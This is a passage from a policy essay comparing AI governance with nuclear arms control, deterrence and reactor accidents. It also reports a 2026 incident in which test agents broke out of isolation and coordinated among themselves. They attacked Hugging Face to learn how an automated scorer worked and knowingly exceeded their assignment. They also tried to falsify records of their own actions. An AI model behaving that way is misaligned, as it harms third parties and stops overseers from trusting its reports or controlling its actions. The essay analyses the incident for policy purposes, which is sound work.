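With these numbers, inspectors could leave small clusters alone and visit medium-sized ones a few times a year, but they would have to watch the largest almost continuously.

Under an AI treaty, inspectors would monitor chips instead of accounting for nuclear material. Keeping track of chips should be easier than keeping track of plutonium, because chips are separate objects with serial numbers, while 0.2 percent of a plant's plutonium can be lost in its pipes. But nuclear inspectors can often stop once they know that the material is there. AI inspectors would also have to know what the chips are doing, since a chip used to answer customers' questions can later help train a banned model.

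Finding that out means looking inside data centres, and Hinton told One Decision that no country would allow access to its servers because the visitors could "see everything". Hatz describes a study by Ding that supports Hinton's worry. When the United States cooperated with other countries on nuclear safety, more complex technology required more trust between the two sides, because sharing information about it risked exposing secrets. Inspectors might avoid this problem by measuring electricity use, or the traffic between chips, without reading the data itself. The owners would have to trust that the instruments revealed nothing more, and the inspectors would need assurance that the owners had not tampered with them.

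Enforcement is the weakest part of the nuclear model. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council but cannot punish anyone, and each of the five recognized nuclear powers has a veto on the Council. If an AI treaty left punishment to the Council, the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, could each block action against itself. Baruch made the same complaint about the veto in 1946. The two countries could threaten to withhold chips from a smaller country that broke the treaty, but their main threat against each other would be to resume their own development. Fermi and Rabi would similarly have relied on American atomic bombs if the Soviet Union had broken its pledge.

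### Comparing chips with fissile material

All of this assumes that advanced chips can play the part that plutonium and enriched uranium play in safeguards.

| | Fissile material | Advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Hard to make, and a bomb needs only kilograms | Hard to make, and training a frontier model takes many thousands |
| Producers | Several countries, each with its own plants | One company dominates manufacture and another supplies its essential machines |
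| Detectability | Radioactive, and inspectors can measure its enrichment | Large data centres are easy to see, but not what they compute |
| Copying the product | Every bomb needs more material | Anyone who has a finished model's files can copy them |
| Civil demand | Mostly uranium far below weapons grade | The same chips serve businesses and consumers across the economy |

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues against the comparison. It says the two technologies differ in how widely people can use them, how easily governments can keep others from getting the inputs, and whether their strategic value comes all at once or gradually.

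Nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy, whereas AI has uses in nearly every industry. This difference is a strong objection to controlling AI in general. It is a weaker objection to banning one class of AI, for the reasons that apply to the H-bomb, but AI's wide use would still make such a ban more expensive to check. Most of the chips that inspectors had to monitor would be used for harmless work, and their owners would resent the intrusion.

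AI Frontiers argues that AI has no input equivalent to plutonium or enriched uranium. It accepts that the chip industry is now highly concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most cutting-edge chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML, and Nvidia dominates design. But smugglers have reportedly moved advanced Nvidia chips into China on a large scale, and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make equally good ones. Better algorithms can also make up for worse chips.

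This exaggerates the contrast. Plutonium and enriched uranium are industrial products, just as chips are, and the American monopoly on them lasted only four years. Countries as poor as Pakistan and North Korea later made their own. TSMC and ASML have kept their lead for longer. The smuggling is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it took place under export controls that China opposes and has no duty to help enforce. Under a treaty that China had signed, inspectors could count chips inside the country. But a bomb needs a minimum amount of fissile material however well it is designed, and nobody knows of a comparable minimum for the number of chips that a given AI system requires.

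The third difference is that even one crude nuclear weapon changes how other countries have to treat its owner, while a slightly better AI model is only slightly more useful. AI Frontiers cites this as a reason the nuclear framework does not fit AI, and it does make a threshold harder to choose. But it also makes cheating less rewarding. A country that hides eight kilograms of plutonium may have a bomb, whereas one that hides a few hundred chips gets a somewhat more capable model than it is allowed. AI inspectors could therefore tolerate small violations that would be disastrous in a nuclear agreement.

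AI Frontiers concedes that superintelligence might have an all-or-nothing effect if it gave its creator a lasting advantage, but calls it "an ambiguous and unproven concept". The disagreement with advocates of a ban is largely about whether superintelligence would have this effect. The article's preferred models, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, set standards for a technology that many people already use. These models look sensible for AI that improves steadily and does ordinary harm, but standards for products on the market would arrive too late if the danger comes from the first superintelligent system.

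Arms control between the superpowers, the subject of a 2023 case study by Baker, is a more favourable precedent for verification. Unlike the NPT, those agreements restrained the countries in the lead, and from the late 1980s American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites. Each side needed a good chance of finding a violation big enough to matter before the other could benefit from it, but did not need to be sure of finding every hidden missile.

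The same standard would help an AI treaty, since big projects are harder to hide. Suppose inspectors have a 20 percent chance of finding each secret data centre, independently of the others. If a banned training run needs ten data centres, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. If it needs two, the chance is only 36 percent. Verification could therefore work reasonably well as long as dangerous AI needs a lot of hardware, but would get steadily worse if the amount needed fell.

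### A threshold that erodes

The cost of using AI has been falling fast. Suppose the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops 13-fold a year. The table applies that rate and a slower one to a task that costs $1 billion today.

| | Cost falls 13-fold a year | Cost falls threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| After one year | $77 million | $333 million |
| After two years | $5.9 million | $111 million |
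| After three years | $455,000 | $37 million |

At the faster rate, a small business could afford in three years what only a giant company or a government can afford today.

The 13-fold rate does not apply directly to training. It describes how quickly the price of having a model do a task falls. That price can fall because a developer has trained a small model to imitate a large one, but a treaty would prevent anyone from training the large one in the first place. Cheaper chips and lower profit margins also reduce the price, but they don't reduce the number of operations a training run needs, which is what a compute threshold would limit. How long a threshold stays effective depends on how quickly developers learn to get the same capability from fewer operations. That rate is probably lower than the rate at which answers get cheaper, though even a threefold yearly improvement would quickly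 make a threshold less effective.

In the earlier example, a cluster of 10,000 chips needed about 290 days to reach the limit. After two years of threefold annual improvements, the same cluster could produce an equally capable model in about 32 days. The training run would use a ninth of the permitted operations, so it would be legal unless the members had lowered the limit.

Nuclear inspectors have never had this problem. According to Moore's article, the IAEA still uses the uranium quantities from its first safeguards glossary, published in 1980. Its figure of 8 kilograms for plutonium is twice the American figure of 4 because the two rest on different assumptions. Enrichment has become much cheaper since the 1940s, which has helped some countries get the bomb, but a bomb still takes kilograms of material. An agreement with a fixed threshold could therefore last for decades.

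The members of an AI treaty could keep lowering the limit, but each reduction would restrict more universities and businesses not working on superintelligence. Eventually they would have to choose between a limit that was too high to be safe and one that interfered with ordinary computing. They could postpone that choice by restricting research on more efficient training, but a team of researchers with a modest number of chips would be much harder to detect than a large data centre.

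Advocates of restraint can reply that a limit doesn't have to last for ever to be worth having. AI Frontiers itself says that export controls give the country using them "a window of time" before others catch up, and that the real question is what to do with it. How long the window would stay open depends on the margin of safety. If superintelligence would take *m* times the permitted compute today, and the compute it needs falls by a factor of *f* each year, the limit holds for

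log *m* ÷ log *f* years.

A margin of 1,000 would last a little over six years at a threefold annual rate and under three years at a 13-fold rate. The margin, *m*, is the least certain part of this estimate because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence needs. If the true margin is 10, it would last about two years at the threefold rate.

Even a few years of delay could be valuable if researchers used them to learn how to control more capable systems. They could also build the "technical and governance tools" for a longer slowdown that the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" asked for (Euronews, 2026). But developers keep learning to train models more efficiently while diplomats negotiate, so waiting for perfect monitoring loses part of the delay a treaty is meant to provide. Governments could begin by registering large clusters of chips, which requires no new technology, while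 engineers work out how to check what the chips are doing.

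## Deterrence and the proposal for mutual sabotage

The nuclear superpowers refrained from attacking each other because each expected the other to retaliate, not because they relied on inspectors. In March 2025, three American writers proposed using threats in a similar way to stop any country from gaining a dominant position in AI.

### How nuclear deterrence works

Deterrence means discouraging an opponent from doing something by making it look likely to fail or to do the opponent more harm than good. Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike forces, weapons that would survive a surprise attack and could devastate the attacker. Attacking a country that has them would be suicidal, even if the attacker destroyed most of that country's arsenal. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described these forces on the 80,000 Hours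 podcast in March 2026. The United States spreads its warheads among silos, bombers and submarines, Britain relies on submarines alone, and Russia and China move some of their missiles around on trucks.

The need for a second strike also gives governments a reason to build more weapons, so deterrence restrained the use of nuclear weapons but not their production. Suppose a government wants 20 warheads to survive any attack. If its rival could destroy 90 percent of its arsenal, it needs 200 warheads. If the rival's missiles improve enough to destroy 98 percent, it needs 1,000, and the rival then has a reason to expand its own arsenal. The United States has also long targeted its enemies' nuclear weapons to reduce the number they could fire back in a war, which encourages those enemies to build more.

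### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the usual name for the nuclear standoff. Hendrycks directs the center that released the 2023 extinction statement, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their argument has four steps:

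1. A country that alone had superintelligence could develop new weapons so fast that it dominated its rivals, perhaps even making their nuclear arsenals useless. If it lost control of the system, its rivals would be in danger too.
2. The rivals would therefore not wait. They would sabotage the project, covertly at first and openly if that failed.
3. They would be able to, because frontier AI depends on large data centres that are hard to hide or protect.
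4. Each country, expecting this, would not try to dominate.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that this standoff will arise by default and that governments should make it safer. They would tell each other what would provoke them, begin with mild responses, build data centres far from cities, and let other governments check how those centres are used. They would also avoid fortifying AI projects so heavily that rivals could no longer disrupt them. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1972, when they agreed to limit missile defences and so left each other able to retaliate.

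MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Under MAD, a country could build as many weapons as it liked as long as it did not use them, whereas under MAIM it could be attacked for what it was developing. Michael Mazarr of RAND, a US research organization, argues that this "inverts the true logic" of MAD, which kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first (Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*). Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that MAIM relies on pre-emption rather than retaliation. They say the argument for MAIM rests on the features of AI, and they compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

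This answers Mazarr's objection, but it means that the absence of nuclear war is not evidence that MAIM would work. Attacks on unfinished weapons programmes are a better but less encouraging precedent. After the 2025 strikes on Iran, inspectors knew less about where its enriched uranium was. From 1945 to 1949, the United States could have attacked the Soviet bomb project without fear of nuclear retaliation, but never did. According to Winter-Levy, American leaders did not want to start another war and thought the public would not tolerate such an attack.

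### Seeing progress and agreeing on a red line

MAIM requires rivals to know how far a project has progressed. In 1949, aircraft fitted with paper filters collected fallout from the first Soviet atomic test, but some senior American officials still did not want to believe the evidence. Iskander Rehman, who recounts this in an analysis for West Point's Modern War Institute, expects no equivalent of those filters for detecting the first superintelligence. He thinks people may take some time to recognize it even once it exists.

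Jason Ross Arnold explains part of the difficulty in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Intelligence agencies can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on better algorithms, which are much harder to see from outside. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers with a model that had cost far less to develop than its American competitors.

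Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade countries to accept inspections. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls this circular, because a government would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Both sides must also know what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks suggests drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", his term for the fully automated AI research that also worries Hinton. But a country could approach that line in steps too small for any one to justify an attack. Abecassis adds that this line comes dangerously late, because a decisive weapon might soon follow automated research. He would draw it much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could monitor chips and data centres more easily, but enforcing the earlier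 line would delay some of AI's benefits.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without specifying exactly what would trigger it. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. Mild sabotage could also serve as a warning before anything worse. They are right that some vagueness is tolerable, but the power grid is an easy case because any government knows that blacking out another country is hostile. A company that automates one more research task may not think it has done anything hostile.

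### Whether sabotage would work without starting a war

A project might survive an attack because its owner could rebuild a data centre or move the work elsewhere, as Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. In the simulated crises that Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both carried on more slowly. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even if it only slowed a determined country down. That delay would be useful to anyone who wants more time for safety research.

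Sabotage can slow a project, however, without deterring a country from attempting it. A country that starts a nuclear war may lose its cities, while one whose superintelligence project is sabotaged loses what it would also have given up by holding back. Rehman and two RAND colleagues raised this objection early on. Suppose success is worth 100, the attempt costs 5, and sabotage works nine times out of ten. The attempt still has an expected value of 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5. To deter it, rivals would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project.

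The target can threaten to retaliate. In 2018 the United States declared that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better protection for AI projects would make the problem worse. If covert sabotage stopped working, rivals could threaten only open military attack, which would be "dangerously unstable". Keeping projects vulnerable avoids that but leaves them open to theft.

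In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (2025), Delaney estimates that MAIM has about a 25 percent chance of working if the United States leads. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that China would then delay American development by at least six months through attacks, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. These are personal judgements, like Hinton's estimate of extinction. The same figures also imply a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which is a large risk to take for a 25 percent chance of restraint.

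### When a rival would strike

A government deciding whether to attack has to weigh two dangers. Let *p* be the chance that the other country is about to achieve dominance, *D* the cost of being dominated, and *E* the cost of the escalation that an attack would cause. If an attack is sure to stop the project, it is worth making when

*p* × *D* > *E*.

Suppose *D* is 100 and *E* is 30, so the government attacks if *p* is above 30 percent. Out of 1,000 suspicious projects, 100 are real bids for dominance and 900 are harmless, such as data centres for an ordinary cloud service. The government's intelligence agency raises the alarm for 80 percent of the real bids and 20 percent of the harmless projects. That makes 80 correct alarms and 180 false ones. After an alarm, *p* is therefore 80 ÷ 260, or about 31 percent, which is just enough to justify an attack.

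The table shows what happens if the consequences of escalation are slightly worse, or if the intelligence is better. With better intelligence, the agency raises the alarm for 95 percent of real bids and 2 percent of harmless projects.

| Intelligence | Cost of escalation | Decision after an alarm | Harmless projects attacked | Real bids missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 30 | Attack | 180 of 900 | 20 of 100 |
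| Poor | 35 | Do nothing | None | All 100 |
| Good | 30 or 35 | Attack | 18 of 900 | 5 of 100 |

With poor intelligence, a small change in the estimated harm from escalation makes the government switch from attacking 180 harmless projects to ignoring every real bid. Nobody could estimate that harm so precisely. Poor intelligence also weakens countries' incentive to hold back. In the first row, a country with a harmless project still runs a one in five risk of attack, and in the second, a country that bids for dominance runs no risk.

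The decision depends on what leaders believe, and they may be wrong. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), warns that fear of a rival's coming advantage could provoke an attack even if the advantage is imaginary. Arnold adds that each side might attack first because it expects the other to.

In the same volume, Sarah Kreps uses this uncertainty to argue against going slowly. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close anyone is, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees, because racing already leads companies to cut corners on safety. Kreps has a good argument against a slowdown that leaves governments guessing, but inspections could also reduce the uncertainty, without anyone having to build a dangerous system first.

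### Whether the advantage would be sudden or gradual

Rivals have a reason to strike only if a lead in AI can turn into dominance. Hiroshima showed in a day what an atomic bomb could do, and Japan surrendered soon afterwards. Rehman doubts that even a powerful AI would have such an immediate effect, since countries took years or decades to absorb electricity and the internet. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. Scientists would still have to test its discoveries, and factories would have to make the products. If change is this gradual, one country may never be able to impose its will on the rest, and attacking its data centres may never make sense.

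Hiroshima made the bomb's power obvious at once, but the military advantage took years to build, as York pointed out. With AI, the advantage could come first, and outsiders might recognize an advance only after its owner had begun to use it.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that automated AI research could make progress sudden. Suppose one country automates its research six months before another, and its research then runs ten times as fast. By the time the second country does the same, the first country's lead has grown from six months' to five years' worth of progress at the old pace.

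Research might speed up much less than that, because experiments need chips as well as ideas. The country that is behind could also steal the new model. The delays in testing and manufacturing that Mazarr describes would remain, though they would matter less for cyberattacks, which need no factory. Nobody knows which of these effects would be largest. A sudden advantage is plausible enough for governments to plan for, but far from certain enough to justify starting a war.

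MAIM works only if progress is neither too slow nor too fast. If progress is slow, no country becomes dominant and nobody needs to attack. If automated research could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, as some of MAIM's critics think possible, rivals would have no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time at months to years. An agreement not to fully automate AI research would depend less on the speed of progress, because governments would make it before full automation started.

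### AI and second-strike forces

Winter-Levy and Lalwani examine whether AI could end nuclear deterrence by removing a country's ability to retaliate. An attacker could try to destroy all the country's weapons at once, disable the networks that command them, or shoot down the missiles that survived. They think AI would help with each method but probably not make any of them reliable.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They are quiet, radar hardly works under water, and the search area covers tens of millions of square miles. An attacker would need to locate all of them at once, since a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Missiles on trucks are more vulnerable, because AI is good at finding patterns in satellite images, but their owner can use decoys or hang netting over the roads. Even if an attacker had an independent 99 percent chance of finding each of 100 trucks,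 it would find them all only 37 percent of the time.

Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a missile defence system that could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Cyberattacks on command networks are the greatest uncertainty, but even these might not prevent retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry a letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation if an attack has destroyed the country. An attacker also cannot rehearse these methods on the real target.

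AI can help hide weapons as well as find them. The RAND researcher Edward Geist has argued that AI could act as a "fog of war machine" that protects deterrence, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. Rehman expects AI to "accelerate and distort" deterrence without ending it. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) is more worried that a large lead in AI could undermine deterrence.

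Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress could open a dangerous window before other countries adapted. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough to destroy them all. If AI helped a country make better use of intelligence it had already collected, another such window could open without the country's rivals noticing. Fear of this might be enough to restart an arms race. A government that doubted its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack could build more warheads or let junior officers launch them, which would make an accident more likely.

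If second-strike forces do survive, the case for racing to superintelligence is weaker. Nuclear weapons could protect a country that fell behind in AI, as atomic bombs would have protected the United States in York's scenarios. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, yet they have little power to make it do things it strongly opposes. This protection would not help a country that has neither nuclear weapons nor an ally with them, and it would not stop an AI system that had escaped human control. But the United States and China could each lose the race without losing their independence, so each would have less reason to race or to attack the other's data centres.

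Mazarr would strengthen this protection instead of threatening sabotage. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would make its own infrastructure harder to damage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend resilience, drawing on what stabilized the Cold War rivalry. Neither plan would slow AI development, and Mazarr wants the United States to keep investing so that it does not fall far behind. Both could still help advocates of restraint, because slowing down is less risky for a country that can withstand an attack.

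## Reactor accidents and the slowdown of nuclear power

Holding back a technology can also cause deaths, and the main nuclear example is the long slowdown in building nuclear power stations. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 came early in that slowdown. Some advocates of restraint expect an AI accident to serve as a similar warning, bad enough to change policy but limited enough to recover from. Their opponents reply that fear of accidents held back a safe source of energy, and that fear of AI could do similar damage.

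### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that sent water to the steam generators failed at one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, but its fuel was still hot and needed cooling. A valve opened to relieve the pressure and stuck open, but instruments in the control room indicated that it had closed, so the operators did not realize they were losing coolant. They cut back the emergency water because the system seemed to be filling up, and part of the core melted.

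Very little radiation escaped. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, estimates in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* that the 2 million people nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Studies found no detectable health effects.

Even so, the accident had a greater effect on nuclear regulation than any other event, according to the NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident*. The commission tightened its rules on equipment, operator training and emergency drills. It based at least two inspectors at every plant and required operators to report significant events immediately. The industry set up its own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, to police safety.

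Chernobyl was far worse. On 26 April 1986, operators at the plant in Soviet Ukraine were running a safety test with some protective systems switched off. A flaw in the reactor's design let its power surge, and explosions tore the building open. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months. Radioactive iodine later caused epidemics of thyroid cancer in parts of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, though only 1 to 2 percent of cases were fatal, according to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*.

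Estimates of total deaths vary widely because nobody can tell which cancers among millions of lightly exposed people came from the accident. Anthropocene Institute's *What if Chernobyl had been a coal burning power plant* (2026), a report that favours nuclear power, gives a range of 50 to 5,000. A 2006 report for the Greens in the European Parliament put the eventual toll at 30,000 to 60,000.

The Soviet government said nothing in public about the 1986 Chernobyl accident until a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. Within five months of the accident, governments had agreed on a convention that obliges countries to notify each other of accidents that could spread radiation across borders. In 1989, nuclear operators from East and West founded an association to review one another's plants.

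### Hinton's forecast and the break-in at Hugging Face

In his Guardian interview of November 2026, Hinton compared the July break-in at Hugging Face to Three Mile Island, a dangerous warning but not yet a real disaster, according to *AI教父辛顿* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技. He predicted that "either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl." He had in mind a cyberattack, by AI systems acting alone or on somebody's orders, that blacks out a large area or shuts down the world's financial system. He said "we could recover from it" but that it would make world leaders other than Trump take notice, according to Landymore.

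In August, two researchers from METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published an investigation of the break-in at OpenAI's offices, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents in a test of hacking skills. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but roughly 1,200 found a way to communicate. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face.

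Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of unintended faults in the test. These agents began looking for another way to get a passing score, and the investigators concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Stealing the answers seems to have been a lesser aim. The agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment, but joined in anyway. They also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7 percent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated.

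OpenAI chose the period that the investigators could examine and had the right to redact private information. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions without a note in the text. The three of them had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The broad account is probably sound, but the percentages are less certain.

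OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). It also paused some of its training twice. In late September, according to Ma, it disclosed more hacks by its agents, some of which happened after it had added safeguards. Around the same time, it shelved the launch of a model called Astra that had failed its safety tests, but a later version was on the market by December.

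The US government did less. Senators held a closed briefing on 16 September. Afterwards, Hinton told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. Six companies agreed with the White House on voluntary measures. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

### A reactor has no goals

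The agents at OpenAI were pursuing a goal, unlike a bomb, or the stuck valve at Three Mile Island and the instruments that gave operators misleading readings. Without being told to by anyone at OpenAI, the agents organized themselves to reach that goal. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the group.

Hinton expects more capable systems to go further. He told the Atlantic that an AI works out subgoals from whatever goal people give it, and that one of these may be to take control away from people, "because that's the way to get stuff done". The system would not need to hate anyone or be conscious to do this.

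Layered safeguards can be less reliable against an agent that keeps trying to get past them. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in autumn 2026 and argued that AI companies should learn from nuclear power stations. He wanted layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that no single human mistake could cause a disaster, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. Such layers work best when they fail independently. If three barriers each fail once in 100 times, and do so independently, all three fail together only once in a million times. But if an agent that gets past the first barrier keeps trying, and has an even chance of getting past each of the others, the chance that all three fail is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 400.

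Running many agents makes this worse. If each of 700 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a gap, there is about a 50 percent chance that at least one will find it, and it can then tell the rest. Repairs are also less reliable than in a reactor, because an agent that can no longer use one route may search for and find another.

Robinson's advice is still good, because much of what went wrong in July was ordinary carelessness. The tasks were faulty and the isolation was incomplete, and a nuclear engineer would have asked about both. AI agents also have an advantage over reactors because they write down their reasoning. The investigators could read why the agents joined the attack, while the operators at Three Mile Island had to guess what was happening inside the core. That advantage lasts only as long as the agents' records are accurate, and these agents were already trying to alter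 them.

### Whether a warning incident produces restraint

Three Mile Island led to new rules within months. President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under the mathematician John Kemeny in April 1979, and it reported in October. The response since July 2026 has depended much more on the company that had the accident.

| | After Three Mile Island | After the Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
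| Outside inquiry | A presidential commission with power to compel evidence | Three researchers, by arrangement with OpenAI |
| New reactors or models | The NRC granted no operating licences for about 11 months | OpenAI paused some work and shelved one launch |
| The plant's or company's other systems | The undamaged reactor next door stayed shut until 1985 | OpenAI's existing products stayed on sale |
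| Inspection | At least two NRC inspectors based at every plant | Outside testers, on terms agreed with each company |

METR has called for fuller independent investigations of such incidents, to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says these could take weeks or months. The August investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes.

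The two responses differed largely because of the regulation that existed beforehand. In 1979 every American reactor already needed a licence from the NRC, which could withhold one without new powers from Congress. The NRC's resident inspector scheme had also begun in 1977, and the accident led the commission to expand it. No American agency had comparable powers over AI in July 2026. Advocates who are counting on a warning incident would therefore do well to press for a regulator before it happens.

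Seven years passed between Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, but under Hinton's forecast, less than 18 months would separate the AI equivalents. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, one of the METR investigators described the July attack as a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

Stricter rules are not the same as restraint, however. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American companies kept running their reactors and finished dozens that were under construction. They stopped ordering new ones, but the accident does not explain that well. Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate in *Three Mile Island* that 40 percent of US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. Utilities had already placed their last order in 1978, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

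The same two researchers had earlier set out the other causes in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (2011):

- **Demand.** Electricity use grew by about 7 percent a year until the early 1970s, which doubles it in ten years. After the oil shocks it grew by about 3 percent, which takes more than 23. Utilities like to have 15 to 20 percent more capacity than they need at peak times, and by 1975 they had 35 percent.
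- **Interest rates.** These reached about 20 percent around 1980, which is ruinous for a project that needs billions of dollars years before it earns anything.
- **Construction.** Companies started building some reactors with as little as 10 percent of the design finished, and costs were rising fast well before 1979. Costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, none of which had had a comparable accident.
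- **Competition.** A law of 1978 opened the market to independent power producers, so investors increasingly had to bear the risk of cost overruns themselves.

Koomey and Hultman accept that the new safety rules raised costs and delayed some plants already under construction. They do not think anyone can measure the accident's exact share of the slowdown, but they are convinced that the other causes together did more to prevent new orders. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) disagree, and argue that Three Mile Island turned the public against nuclear power and halted the growth of the American fleet. They start from an official goal of 1,000 reactors by 2000, but that goal was set before demand fell, so it is a poor guide to what utilities would have built without the accident.

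There is better evidence that Chernobyl changed policy. *The electoral consequences of environmental accidents* (Mehic, 2023) shows that the places in Sweden with the most fallout became more likely to vote for the Green Party, even after allowing for earlier views on nuclear power. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023) finds that the accident slowed the growth of nuclear power worldwide. Construction delays in democracies account for the slowdown, which was greater in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves. This suggests that coal, oil and gas interests used the public's fear to their advantage.

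An accident can produce restraint when voters are frightened and a powerful industry gains from the delay. The nuclear industry was also short of customers at the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. AI companies have more than a billion users and are spending as fast as they can build, so a warning incident would have to slow an industry that is still growing. No industry is as well placed to profit from a halt in AI as coal was to profit from a halt in nuclear power.

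### The case that fear of reactors cost lives

Opponents of restraint compare nuclear power with the fuels people burned in its place. Our World in Data, a research site based at Oxford, attributes about 25 deaths to each terawatt-hour of electricity from coal, nearly all of them from air pollution, and about 0.03 to each terawatt-hour from nuclear power. The nuclear figure includes deaths from Chernobyl and the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan.

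The comparison with coal holds even if Chernobyl killed 50,000 people. The world's reactors have produced roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours, so nuclear power would have caused about 0.5 deaths per terawatt-hour, a fiftieth of coal's figure. The Anthropocene Institute calculates that if the Soviet Union had built a coal plant at Chernobyl instead, the plant would have killed between 33,728 and 106,002 people without any accident.

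The best evidence that restraint itself killed people comes from Germany, which closed about half its nuclear capacity after Fukushima and the rest by 2023. The reactors had already been paid for, so high construction costs cannot explain why they closed. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data and machine learning to estimate how each of Germany's other power plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity. In a 2019 working paper, they estimated that the resulting air pollution caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year. In the version published in 2022, they estimated the total cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it the value of lives lost. The true cost would be lower if the closures also led Germany to build wind and solar power sooner.

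Much larger claims rest on the worldwide slowdown. Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*, citing a later version of Qian's research with two colleagues, reports that nearly 400 fewer reactors were built after Chernobyl than earlier trends implied, and that each could have saved more than 800,000 years of life. Together, these figures imply a loss of about 320 million years of life, but only if the earlier growth would have continued. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) says the research shows that Chernobyl ended reactor construction in the United States, but utilities there had stopped ordering reactors eight years before the accident. If cost and demand would have stopped a reactor anyway, the loss of life from not building it cannot be attributed to fear of accidents.

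Advocates of restraint who credit Three Mile Island with slowing nuclear power also have to accept that the slowdown led to more coal smoke. But opponents can blame the accident for deaths from that smoke only if they show that utilities would otherwise have kept building. The German closures do not raise that question, and they favour the opponents.

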